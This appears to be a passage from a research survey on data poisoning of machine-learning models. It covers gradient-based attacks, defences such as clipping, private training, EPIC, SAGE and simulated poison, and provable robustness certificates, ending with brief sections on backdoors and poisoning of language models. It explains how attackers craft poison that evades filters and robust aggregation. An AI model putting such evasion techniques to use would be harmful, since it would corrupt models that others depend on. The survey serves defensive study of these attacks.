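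Under Adam, the same images mainly delayed the network's best accuracy, from the fourth epoch to the sixth at a poisoned weight of 1% and to the 22nd at 20%. Gradient ascent at 20% delayed it to the 34th epoch and lowered it to 61%, from 67% without an attack. But when Bouaziz and colleagues used Adam to train a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, gradient ascent and the orthogonal attack ruined the model if the poisoned weight was high enough.

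They also tested the images against MultiKrum, a rule meant to discard malicious gradients before averaging. It builds on Blanchard and colleagues' Krum, which scores each gradient by the sum of its squared distances to its nearest neighbours and uses only the gradient with the lowest score. MultiKrum averages many low-scoring gradients. They applied it to the gradients of individual examples and assumed that at most 10% were malicious.

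At a poisoned weight of 5%, MultiKrum kept fewer than one in a thousand of the images made for gradient ascent or the orthogonal attack. It kept 91% of those made for "little is enough", and accuracy fell drastically. That attack shifts each entry of the gradient by an amount related to the ordinary variation between clean examples, so distance alone does not distinguish the poisoned gradients from clean ones. At a weight of 1%, MultiKrum kept 92% of the "little is enough" images, but accuracy fell much less. At 20%, twice the proportion it was set to tolerate, it kept at least 85% of the images from each of the three attacks.

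The poisoned images in the main tests only needed valid pixel values, and many would not have passed for photographs. Bouaziz and colleagues also compared three sets of permitted images under SGD: any numbers, any valid image, and only images very close to a real one. Each further restriction weakened the attack. Victims also lost less accuracy if they kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy instead of the final one.

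Even the restricted versions assume the attacker can respond to every step. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test an attacker who can compute poison only a few times during training, or one who must estimate the victim's parameters with a surrogate model.

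## How well do defences that act on gradients work?

The victim cannot tell at first which examples are poisoned, but controls how training turns gradients into parameter updates. The victim can limit the length of the poisoned part of the minibatch gradient, remove some of the k poisoned examples, or train the model to respond less to them. These defences also affect clean examples, so they usually reduce accuracy somewhat.

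### Clipping and noise

Clipping shortens any example's gradient that is longer than a threshold C, without changing its direction:

clip(∇ℓᵢ, C) = ∇ℓᵢ · min(1, C/‖∇ℓᵢ‖)

If the victim clips each example's gradient to norm C before averaging over a minibatch of size B, k poisoned examples in that minibatch can add at most kC/B to its gradient. In the CIFAR-10 case with 500 poisoned images, the poison can add at most 3.9C per epoch, however extreme the images are.

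Clipping each example's gradient to length C limits which models an attacker can produce. Training settles only where the clean and poisoned contributions to the gradient cancel, so the average clipped clean gradient there can have length at most λC/(1 − λ), where λ is the poisoned share of the data. At a poisoned share of 1%, this limit is C/99. An indiscriminate attacker will find it hard to stay within the limit, because a model that misclassifies many clean examples usually has a long clean gradient. A targeted attacker may be unaffected, because a model can fit all the clean data and still misclassify the target.

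Clipping also does little about the imbalance late in training, when most clean gradients are far shorter than C but the gradients of poisoned examples the model hasn't fitted may not be. A lower threshold would help, but it would also shorten the clean gradients early in training, when the model has most to learn from them.

Differentially private training, or DP-SGD, adds random noise to the clipped gradients:

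θ ← θ − (η/B) [Σᵢ clip(∇ℓᵢ, C) + σCz]

Here z contains an independent random number for each parameter, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the amount of noise. The method was designed to protect privacy by ensuring that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a fixed factor, apart from a small chance of failure. The natural logarithm of this factor is called the privacy loss, so a smaller value means stronger privacy.

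The noise hides one poisoned example much better than it hides hundreds that push in the same direction. Suppose the victim trains for 40 epochs with σ = 1. Ignoring the learning rate, the noise along any one direction totals only about 0.98C, because random pushes partly cancel. A single poisoned example adds at most 0.31C, but 500 that always push the same way could add up to 156C.

### What clipping does to real attacks

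Hong and colleagues proposed clipping gradients and adding noise to them as a general defence after measuring the gradients of poisoned examples. In one test, they laid images of coats over pictures of dresses and kept the label "dress". The poisoned gradients were longer than the clean ones on average and pointed partly the opposite way. The difference in length was greater when they retrained a network that had already learned the clean data. With a backdoor triggered by a small white square, the differences were large at first but shrank as the network learned the trigger.

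They then attacked trained models with feature collision, adding one poisoned example at a time during retraining. In a successful attack on a classifier of shopping records, the poisoned gradient was on average 7.5 times as long as a clean one. With clipping and noise, it was 1.1 times as long, and the attack failed.

Across many targets, clipping alone reduced the success rate on shopping records from 47% to 9%, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clipping reduced the rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost nearly half its accuracy. Combining clipping with noise achieved the same reduction on CIFAR-10 with an accuracy loss of about 15%. This measure of success favours the attacker, who could try up to 100 different poisoned examples per target and needed only one of them to work at some point during retraining.

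Attackers can respond to clipping by planting more examples. When Hong and colleagues allowed this on the shopping records, the attack succeeded at least 94% of the time at every clipping threshold. Lowering the threshold from 8 to 0.1 raised the average number of poisoned examples needed from 1.08 to 5.43. The number rose only fivefold while the threshold fell 80-fold, probably because the lower threshold shortened the clean gradients too.

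Adding a lot of noise reduced the success rate of these attacks to 7% in a logistic regression model and to zero in a small neural network, but the models lost 75% and 61% of their accuracy. This is partly because DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise throughout training, even as the gradients shrink. Hong and colleagues suggest adjusting the noise to the average gradient length in the previous epoch. They did not test this change, which would give up the privacy guarantee.

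A model can retain some protection from earlier private training. When a model was trained privately on clean data and then retrained in the ordinary way on poisoned data, a single planted example succeeded 17% of the time instead of 47%. With several planted examples, the attack always succeeded, but it needed an average of 3.5 examples instead of 1.8.

Clipping can also make an attack more damaging. Against one strong indiscriminate attack on a linear classifier, with 40 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, it increased the accuracy loss from 18% to 22%. Most of the poisoned examples were identical, so their gradients still matched after clipping. Hong and colleagues consider the attack unrealistic because the poisoned images look nothing like ordinary data.

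### The cost of private training

Gradient matching uses hundreds of poisoned images whose gradients are meant to agree, so overcoming it takes a lot of noise. In the *Witches' Brew* experiments, Geiping and colleagues had to give up more than 20 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 to push the attack's success rate below 15%. When Yang and colleagues later trained for 40 epochs, private training reduced the attack's success rate from 25% to 2% and accuracy from 92% to 70%. With 200 epochs, the accuracy loss shrank to 14 points. Private training took only about 6% longer than ordinary training.

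Private training works worst as a defence when the victim trains only the final layer on a fixed feature extractor. Feature-based attacks can then make hundreds of poisoned gradients nearly identical to the one the attacker wants, so averaging removes much of the noise but little of the poison. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues tested this with Bullseye Polytope in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021). The attack succeeded in all 20 trials without a defence, and in 85% of trials with enough noise to reduce accuracy from 92% to 70%.

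Solanki and colleagues studied how private training affects people who coordinate changes to their own data. The minibatch gradient still divides into a clean part and a coordinated part, now both clipped, plus the noise. If the group can choose its data at every step to steer the model towards parameters θ*, then with high probability

‖θ_T − θ*‖ ≤ (1 − ηb)ᵀ ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ + (σC/B) · (√d + s)/b

where d is the number of parameters, s is a small allowance for chance, and b is proportional to the group's share of the data. (This slightly simplifies their bound.) The first term shrinks as training continues, but the second does not, so noise may keep the group from reaching θ* exactly. A larger group reduces both terms. However, the formula guarantees a minimum level of success for the group. It doesn't prove that private training will stop the group from doing better.

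In experiments, groups planted a signal, such as a small patch in a picture, and changed the labels to a chosen class. The stronger the privacy, the larger the group had to be for the signal to work almost every time. This held for pictures, résumés and bank customer records.

The loss of accuracy depended on the data. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86% without privacy to 73% at a privacy loss of 15 and 57% at a privacy loss of 1, using the lowest of three clipping thresholds. These models had already trained without noise on a related set of images. A privacy loss of 15 allows the probability of a training outcome to change by a factor of more than three million, so that model had almost no formal privacy despite the 13-point drop in accuracy. On the bank records, private training reduced accuracy only when the noise was strong.

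### Dropping examples with isolated gradients

Removing poisoned examples lowers k directly, if the victim can find them. Yang and colleagues' method, EPIC, looks for them during training. It builds on their finding that only about 8% of gradient matching's poisoned images are effective when the victim trains from scratch, compared with about 90% in a feature-based attack when the victim trains only a final layer. They attribute the difference to how much more easily small pixel changes can make an image's gradient resemble the target's in one layer than in a whole network.

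The effective images start from different photographs, and their gradients take different paths towards the target's. Early in training, these gradients therefore become unlike those of their class and also unlike one another. EPIC looks for this isolation in four steps:

1. Train normally for a number of epochs.
2. Within each class, choose a set of representative examples so that every example's gradient is as close as possible to that of some representative.
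3. Assign every example to its nearest representative, and drop each representative that has no example assigned to it but itself.
4. Continue training on the rest, and repeat the search every few epochs.

Suppose a class has six examples with gradients 1, 1.1, 1.2, 5, 5.1 and 9, and EPIC chooses three representatives. The best choice is 1.1, either 5 or 5.1, and 9. The example with gradient 9 represents only itself, so EPIC drops it. In a real network, EPIC saves time by comparing only the gradients with respect to the last layer's input.

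Dropping the examples with the highest loss or the lowest confidence works less well. Yang and colleagues found that these rules removed more clean images and missed many effective poisoned ones.

On the 100 CIFAR-10 scenarios of the Schwarzschild benchmark, EPIC reduced gradient matching's success rate from 45% to 1%, while accuracy fell from 95% to 90%. Against a backdoor attack that also uses gradient matching, it reduced success from 79% to 12%. When the victim trained only a final layer, EPIC reduced Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 86% to 1% with no loss of accuracy. Training took only slightly longer, because training on fewer images made up for most of the time spent searching.

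A later test by Han and colleagues raises questions about how EPIC works. EPIC again reduced gradient matching's success rate, from 75–100% to 5–10%, but it removed about 39–40% of the training set, including only about 58 of the 500 poisoned images. Removing the same number of images at random would have caught almost 200, so EPIC was less likely to remove a poisoned image than a clean one.

The two sets of results could still be consistent. If 8% of the poisoned images are effective, that is about 40 images, all of which could be among the 58 that EPIC removed. According to Yang and colleagues, the ineffective ones have similar gradients, so EPIC would tend to keep them. But Han and colleagues did not check which of the 58 were effective, and training on so much less data may also have weakened the attack.

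The results on TinyImageNet are harder to reconcile. Yang and colleagues reported that EPIC reduced Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 40% to zero in ten trials. Han and colleagues found that the rate stayed at 30% in 20 trials, although EPIC removed 40% of the images and accuracy fell by six points.

An attacker who knows about EPIC would need to keep the effective images from becoming isolated. Yang and colleagues argue that crafting this poison would take a great deal of computation and that it might be less effective, but they did not test such an attack.

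### Comparing examples with a few verified ones

Han and colleagues developed SAGE, which cleans the data before training and does not use the victim's gradients. It needs a small set of images that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. For CIFAR-10, they used 20 clean images, two from each of the ten classes, and two poisoned images.

SAGE compares every other training image with this set, using a feature extractor trained on a separate collection of pictures. Let sᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between the features of image i and verified image j, and let vⱼ be 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The score of image i is

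Σⱼ exp(τsᵢⱼ)vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τsᵢⱼ)

where τ controls how strongly the most similar images dominate. SAGE removes images with a score of at least 0.5. Suppose τ is 13, and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.7 to all 20 clean ones. Its score is 0.57, so SAGE removes it. If its similarity to the poisoned examples were 0.8, the score would be 0.27 and SAGE would keep it.

On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average. It removed 1.5–2% of the training set, and between a third and a half of the removed images were clean. After this filtering, feature collision and Bullseye Polytope never succeeded, and gradient matching succeeded in at most 5% of trials. Training the feature extractor took about 30 minutes, and checking 50,000 images took four minutes.

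Accuracy was 0.3 to 2 points lower in defended runs when the victim trained only a final layer, but about 5 points lower when it trained from scratch. Cleaning is unlikely to explain all of the larger drop, because removing 2% of the images should have little effect on accuracy. A filter called Deep k-NN removed only 200 to 250 images in the same tests, yet accuracy fell by about as much. Some other difference between the defended and undefended training runs may be responsible.

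SAGE was less effective on other attacks and data. On TinyImageNet, it found about half of the poisoned images and reduced Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 30% to 10%, with no loss of accuracy. Against four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, it reduced their success rates from around 90% to between 13% and 46%.

Finding the two verified poisoned images may take the most work. If 1% of the images are poisoned, a perfect inspector checking images at random would have to examine about 200 to find two. But Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images of this kind. At that rate, an inspector would have to examine about 1,400. Some of the missed images could also end up among the "clean" examples, and the SAGE experiments did not test the effect of such mistakes.

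SAGE also relies on poisoned images resembling one another. An attacker might make them more varied, though this would weaken the attack somewhat. Han and colleagues discuss this possibility but leave testing it to future work.

### When attackers plan for the filter

Other filters look for examples that are unusual in some way, such as those far from the rest of their class. They can work well when the attacker hasn't tried to evade them. When the victim trained only a final layer, two common filters reduced Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 100% to zero and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. However, Geiping and colleagues set the filters using the exact number of poisoned images, which a real victim would not know.

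Filters have been less reliable for models trained from scratch, and in the *Witches' Brew* experiments they did little better than chance. The MultiKrum experiments showed a similar weakness in robust aggregation, which discards suspicious gradients instead of examples.

Attackers who design their poison to evade filters can do much more damage. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested linear classifiers protected by five kinds of filter. The earlier attacks they tried all failed, but their own attacks, which added 3% poisoned data, raised the error rate of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%.

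These attackers knew the clean training data and the victim's training procedure, which is a worst case. But Koh and colleagues found that poisoned examples could each look normal and still do great damage together, which undermines filtering's basic assumption that poisoned examples look abnormal.

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* reports similar failures for models that predict a number. The attacks evaded leading defences even though the attacker did not know which defence the victim used. In some cases, the defended model performed worse than one with no defence. Many of these defences need an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned, and a wrong estimate can reduce accuracy even when there is no attack. The paper proposes BayesClean, which needs no such estimate and uses the model's uncertainty to decide which examples to reject. It improved on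 earlier defences when the attack was stealthy and a large part of the data was poisoned.

### Training on simulated poison

A victim can also leave the poisoned examples in place and train the model to resist them. Geiping and colleagues do this by attacking their own model during training. At each step, they divide the minibatch at random into images to poison and images to serve as targets. In their strongest setting, they poison about 96 of the 128 images in a minibatch and use the rest as targets.

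The defence first gives the targets a wrong label, the most common one among the images to be poisoned. It then alters those images with a few steps of gradient matching, so that training on them would push the targets towards the wrong label. Finally, it trains the model on the altered images and the targets together, all with their original labels. The model is therefore trained to classify the targets correctly even alongside images designed to make it misclassify them.

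The simulated attack needs only five rounds of adjustment, compared with 250 in *Witches' Brew*. Five are enough partly because the victim knows the model's current parameters and so doesn't need a surrogate.

The defence reduced gradient matching's success rate from 90% to zero in 20 trials of training from scratch, and *MetaPoison*'s from 70% to 10%. It also worked against attacks that the victim had not simulated. When the victim trained only a final layer and simulated gradient matching, the success rates of feature collision and Bullseye Polytope both fell from 100% to zero.

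Poisoned images that come close to the target in feature space no longer make a defended model assign the target to their labelled class. Instead, the model assigns those images to the target's class, as if they were mislabelled.

Where possible, the attackers in these tests trained their surrogate models with the same defence and settings, which Geiping and colleagues found to be the most effective way to adapt. The attack became weaker when the attackers also simulated the defence while computing their poison. Attacks succeeded more often when they poisoned more of the data, but the defence still reduced the success rate when the attacker altered every image in a class.

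These results do not rule out better attacks. Ordinary adversarial training also seemed to stop gradient matching until Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack to it.

A faster version of the defence works well against visible triggers. Geiping and colleagues planted a small patch in 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Pasting pieces of other training images into each picture during training reduced the backdoor's success rate from 70% to 26% for a patch of random noise, and from 80% to 26% for a small logo. This lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point and added no training time. Searching for the most harmful patch at each step took about 20 times as long as ordinary training and gave almost no protection.

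### Comparing the costs

Yang and colleagues compared several defences against gradient matching on the same 100 poisoned CIFAR-10 datasets, training for 40 epochs. The poison was computed without accounting for any of these defences, so the results apply only to attackers who do not adapt to them.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 92.5% | 15 minutes |
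| Deep k-NN filter | 21% | 91.9% | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| Activation clustering filter | 9% | 84.2% | 31 minutes |
| Private training | 2% | 70.3% | 16 minutes |
| Simulated poison, half of each minibatch | 1% | 90.7% | 2 hours 2 minutes |
| Simulated poison, three quarters | 0% | 88.0% | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| EPIC, weakest setting | 2.7% | 90.9% | 22 minutes |
| EPIC, middle setting | 1.3% | 89.0% | 19 minutes |

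EPIC and training on simulated poison give similar protection for a similar loss of accuracy, but simulating the poison takes about six times as long as EPIC.

The attack is easier to defend against in this comparison than in a full training run. Training for 200 epochs raised the attack's success rate against an undefended model from 25% to 45%. EPIC still held it to about 2% or less, but accuracy was 2.5 to 8 points lower than the undefended model's. Yang and colleagues did not test simulated poison at this length because it would have taken too long.

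With larger pixel changes, the attacker succeeded in 90% of 20 undefended trials. The weakest EPIC setting reduced this success rate to 10%, as did putting simulated poison in half of each minibatch. Stopping all 20 attacks required stronger settings, which reduced accuracy by 3 percentage points for EPIC and 4 for simulated poison.

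## Can a limit on the effect of poisoned data be proved?

Researchers tested most of the defences above only against particular attacks, so others might still succeed. A certificate is a proof that covers every attack up to a given size. For a given training procedure, dataset and test input, it gives a number r and guarantees that the prediction will stay the same if an attacker poisons up to r training examples in any way. It therefore rules out every model that would change this prediction, whereas the threshold for cancelling gradients rules out only one damaged model.

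Certified accuracy at r is the fraction of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certificate of at least r. It assumes the attacker can use the whole budget against each test input separately. A missing certificate does not mean that an attack exists, because the proof may be too weak to rule one out.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training set into separate parts, train one model on each part and let the models vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only the example's own content, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, so adding or removing other examples cannot move it to a different part. Each model's training must also be repeatable, with a fixed random seed and sorted data.

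Inserting or deleting one example changes one part, and so changes at most one vote. If that vote moves from the winning label to the runner-up, the gap between them shrinks by two. With v₁ votes for the winner and v₂ for the runner-up, the prediction therefore survives

r = (v₁ − v₂)/2

insertions and deletions, rounded down. (If ties go to the runner-up, the gap counts as one vote smaller.)

Suppose 50 models vote on a stop sign, with 30 votes for "stop", 17 for "speed limit" and 3 for other labels. The gap is 13, so the certificate is 6. If six votes switch from "stop" to "speed limit", "stop" still wins by 24 to 23, but a seventh switch would make "speed limit" the winner. Altering an image counts as two changes, because it removes the original from one part and may add the new version to another. The certificate therefore covers three altered images.

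The argument works for any network, optimiser or kind of poison. Even an example with an enormous gradient can ruin only one model. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting also protects against backdoors if the trigger does not fool models trained on clean data.

Levine and Feizi obtained these results, with training times for all the models on a single GPU:

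| Training data | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half the test images | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| Road signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
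| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | 5 hours |

A certificate can cover at most half as many changes as there are models, but adding models leaves each with less training data. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, gradient matching alters 500 images, and each altered image counts as two changes. A certificate covering all 1,000 changes would need at least 2,000 models, each trained on about 25 images. The best CIFAR-10 result in the table covers nine changes, which is enough for four altered images.

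If a model needs n examples to learn the task, a training set of N examples can be split among N/n models, so voting can certify at most N/(2n) changes. This limit grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on the robustness of any defence. If the conjecture is right, voting among models that learn from as little data as possible comes within a constant factor of that limit.

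Levine and Feizi also designed a version for attackers who can only flip labels. Each model needs less data because all the models share features learned from the whole set of images without using their labels. With 1,000 models, the vote reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the predictions for half the test images were certified against at least 392 flipped labels. This version does not cover clean-label attacks, which alter the images.

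Later papers prove stronger guarantees for this kind of voting. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several models, chosen by a fixed pattern. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) drops the assumption that one flipped label is always enough to change a model's vote. If every model in the stop-sign example could withstand two flips, changing seven votes would take 21 flips instead of seven.

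### Voting among random subsamples

Bagging, an older method, also trains many models and takes a vote, but it draws each model's data at random from the whole training set. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) proves how much poisoned data bagging can tolerate.

Suppose that each model trains on s examples drawn with replacement, and that the attacker alters r of the N training examples. A subsample avoids all the altered examples with probability (1 − r/N)ˢ. In the worst case, every other model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up. If a randomly drawn model votes for the winner with probability p₁ and for the runner-up with probability p₂, the prediction is safe when

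2[1 − (1 − r/N)ˢ] < p₁ − p₂

If 100 of 60,000 handwritten digit images are altered and each subsample contains 100 images, about 15% of the subsamples contain poison. The winning label therefore needs a lead of about 31 percentage points, ignoring a tiny rounding correction. Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models on such subsamples and reached a certified accuracy of 91.1% against 100 poisoned examples, counting each altered image once. Because 1,000 models only estimate the probabilities of the top two labels, the certificates hold with 99.9% confidence instead of certainty.

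Here too, a large certificate requires small subsamples. To cover 1% of the training set, even a unanimous vote needs subsamples of at most 68 examples. For CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues normally used subsamples of 500, which limits the certificate to 69 altered images. Starting from features a network learned from ImageNet improved certified accuracy considerably, but this assumes that nobody had poisoned that network.

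Jia and colleagues also proved that no larger certificate is possible without assumptions about the algorithm that trains the individual models.

### Following the parameters through training

In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) analyse a single model trained by SGD. For each parameter, they calculate a range that contains every value the attacker could have produced. They start with a single point, because the attacker does not control the initial parameters, and update the range after every minibatch.

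Suppose the attacker can replace k of the B examples in a minibatch with anything at all. Sosnin and colleagues clip every entry of each example's gradient to between −κ and κ, since otherwise one example could move a parameter by any amount. For each clean example, they also calculate the largest gradient it could have anywhere in the current range of parameters. The largest possible minibatch gradient for one parameter is then

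g_max = (1/B) × (sum of the B − k largest clean values + kκ)

The poisoned weight k/B thus enters the bound multiplied by κ. The smallest possible gradient, g_min, uses the smallest clean values and −kκ. The new range runs from

θ_min − η g_max to θ_max − η g_min

A model with one parameter shows how the range grows. Each of ten examples has the loss ½(θ − 1)², so its gradient is θ − 1. Training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, every step uses all ten examples, κ is 2, and the attacker can replace one example. At the first step, the nine clean gradients are all −1, so the minibatch gradient lies between

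(−9 − 2)/10 = −1.1 and (−9 + 2)/10 = −0.7

After the step, θ lies between 0.07 and 0.11. This width of 0.04 is twice the learning rate times the poisoned weight times κ.

At the second step, the clean gradients are also uncertain, because they depend on θ. They lie between −0.93 and −0.89, and the new range for θ runs from about 0.130 to 0.214. This range is 0.084 wide, more than twice as wide as the first. The second poisoned gradient added another 0.04, and uncertainty about the clean gradients added the rest.

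Some of this growth comes from the method. To find the lowest possible θ, the calculation combines the lowest old value, 0.07, with a clean gradient that occurs only at the highest, 0.11, although no training run can have both. The clean examples pull high and low values of θ towards each other, so the true range is narrower than the calculated one. After 20 steps, the calculated range is 2.05 wide, compared with a true width of 0.38.

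The calculation also takes the worst k examples separately for each parameter, although a real attacker must use the same examples for all of them. The ranges tend to widen faster in deeper networks and at higher learning rates, and the usual loss for more than two classes gives particularly loose bounds. Larger minibatches help if k stays fixed, because the poisoned examples then have less weight in each minibatch.

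The ranges are also wide because the calculation assumes the worst possible minibatch at every step. *Abstract Gradient Training* suggests a less cautious, probabilistic guarantee when random shuffling spreads the poisoned data across minibatches. In the CIFAR-10 case with 500 poisoned images, some minibatch would contain more than ten of them in fewer than one in 20,000 epochs. The calculation could then assume k = 10 poisoned images per minibatch instead of 128, though the average is far lower.

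### What these ranges have certified

Sosnin and colleagues obtained useful guarantees only for small models, or for the last layers of larger ones, trained with very large minibatches for few epochs. On handwritten digits, they compressed each image to 32 numbers and trained for three epochs with all 60,000 images in one minibatch, so training took only three steps. Against flipped labels, their method never outperformed voting, although voting needed 3,000 models.

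The method worked better when fine-tuning a small network to recognise diseased retinas. The network had already learned from trusted scans, and fine-tuning changed only its dense layer, using scans of a new disease that an attacker might have mislabelled. Each minibatch held 6,000 scans, half of them showing the new disease. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until about 600 labels per minibatch, or 10% of them, could be wrong.

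The calculation is fast compared with training thousands of models. In three of the four applications that Sosnin and colleagues timed, each training step took 1.3 to 2.1 times as long as an ordinary one. In the fourth, which used retinal scans, it took nearly ten times as long.

### Exact certificates

Tighter ranges take much longer to compute. *Abstract Gradient Training* compares several methods on a model with ten parameters and 128 training examples, where the attacker can flip one label. The simple ranges took 2.2 seconds to compute, and their widths added up to 339.7. An exact calculation reduced the total to 15.3 but took 54 minutes. Training the model with each possible flip confirmed that every parameter reached its calculated limit under at least one flip.

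Even exact ranges for the parameters do not give an exact certificate for the predictions, because the ranges include combinations of values that no attack can produce. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by writing the poisoning, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. The problem is mixed-integer, meaning that some unknowns must be whole numbers, such as a variable equal to 0 or 1 that records whether the attacker changes a given training example.

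A solver then computes lower and upper limits on the damage that the worst possible attack can do. Each attack it finds gives a lower limit. A relaxed version of the problem, which allows fractions where the original requires whole numbers, gives an upper limit. When the two limits are equal, the solver has found the worst possible attack and an exact certificate. If time runs out first, the upper limit is still a valid certificate.

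The proof assumes that the initial parameters and the order of minibatches are fixed, and that each poisoned example keeps the position of the example it replaces. The earlier trajectory methods make similar assumptions. An owner who recorded the random seed can use the certificate to check a finished model. The certificate doesn't cover a new run with different shuffling, or an attacker who adds examples and so changes which ones share a minibatch.

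The experiments used single-layer linear models with at most ten input features and 80 to 320 training examples. Each calculation ran for up to an hour on eight processor threads. In a classification problem with 100 training examples, the solver proved the worst case for up to five flipped labels. For six or more, it produced only an upper limit. The earlier trajectory methods could not guarantee any accuracy above 0% in these experiments.

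The largest exact calculations involved about ten parameters, and one of them followed 16 training steps. By comparison, ResNet-18, a common victim model in the gradient-matching experiments, has about 11 million parameters, and training it for 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 takes more than 15,000 steps. Voting works with full-sized networks, but its CIFAR-10 certificates cover less than a hundredth of the amount of poison used in the main attacks.

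### Certificates from private training and for language models

Differentially private training can also provide a certificate. Ignoring the small failure probability, if the privacy loss for one example is ε, changing r examples can multiply or divide the probability of any training outcome by at most exp(rε). Suppose training has a 90% chance of producing a model that labels a given input correctly. The correct label is then guaranteed to remain more likely than a wrong one if rε is below about 1.1. A privacy loss of 0.1 would therefore certify the label against ten changed examples, and a privacy loss of 1 against only one.

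*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) analyzes the noise more precisely and certifies higher accuracy than an earlier analysis of the same training method. Its analysis can also cover changes to the training data and the test input together, as in a backdoor attack. The main poisoning experiments used eight epochs, and the certificates weakened as training continued.

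*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends certificates to models that write text. By its measure, fine-tuning on example answers is substantially more secure than direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Fine-tuning only part of the model makes the certified system respond much faster but weakens the guarantee.
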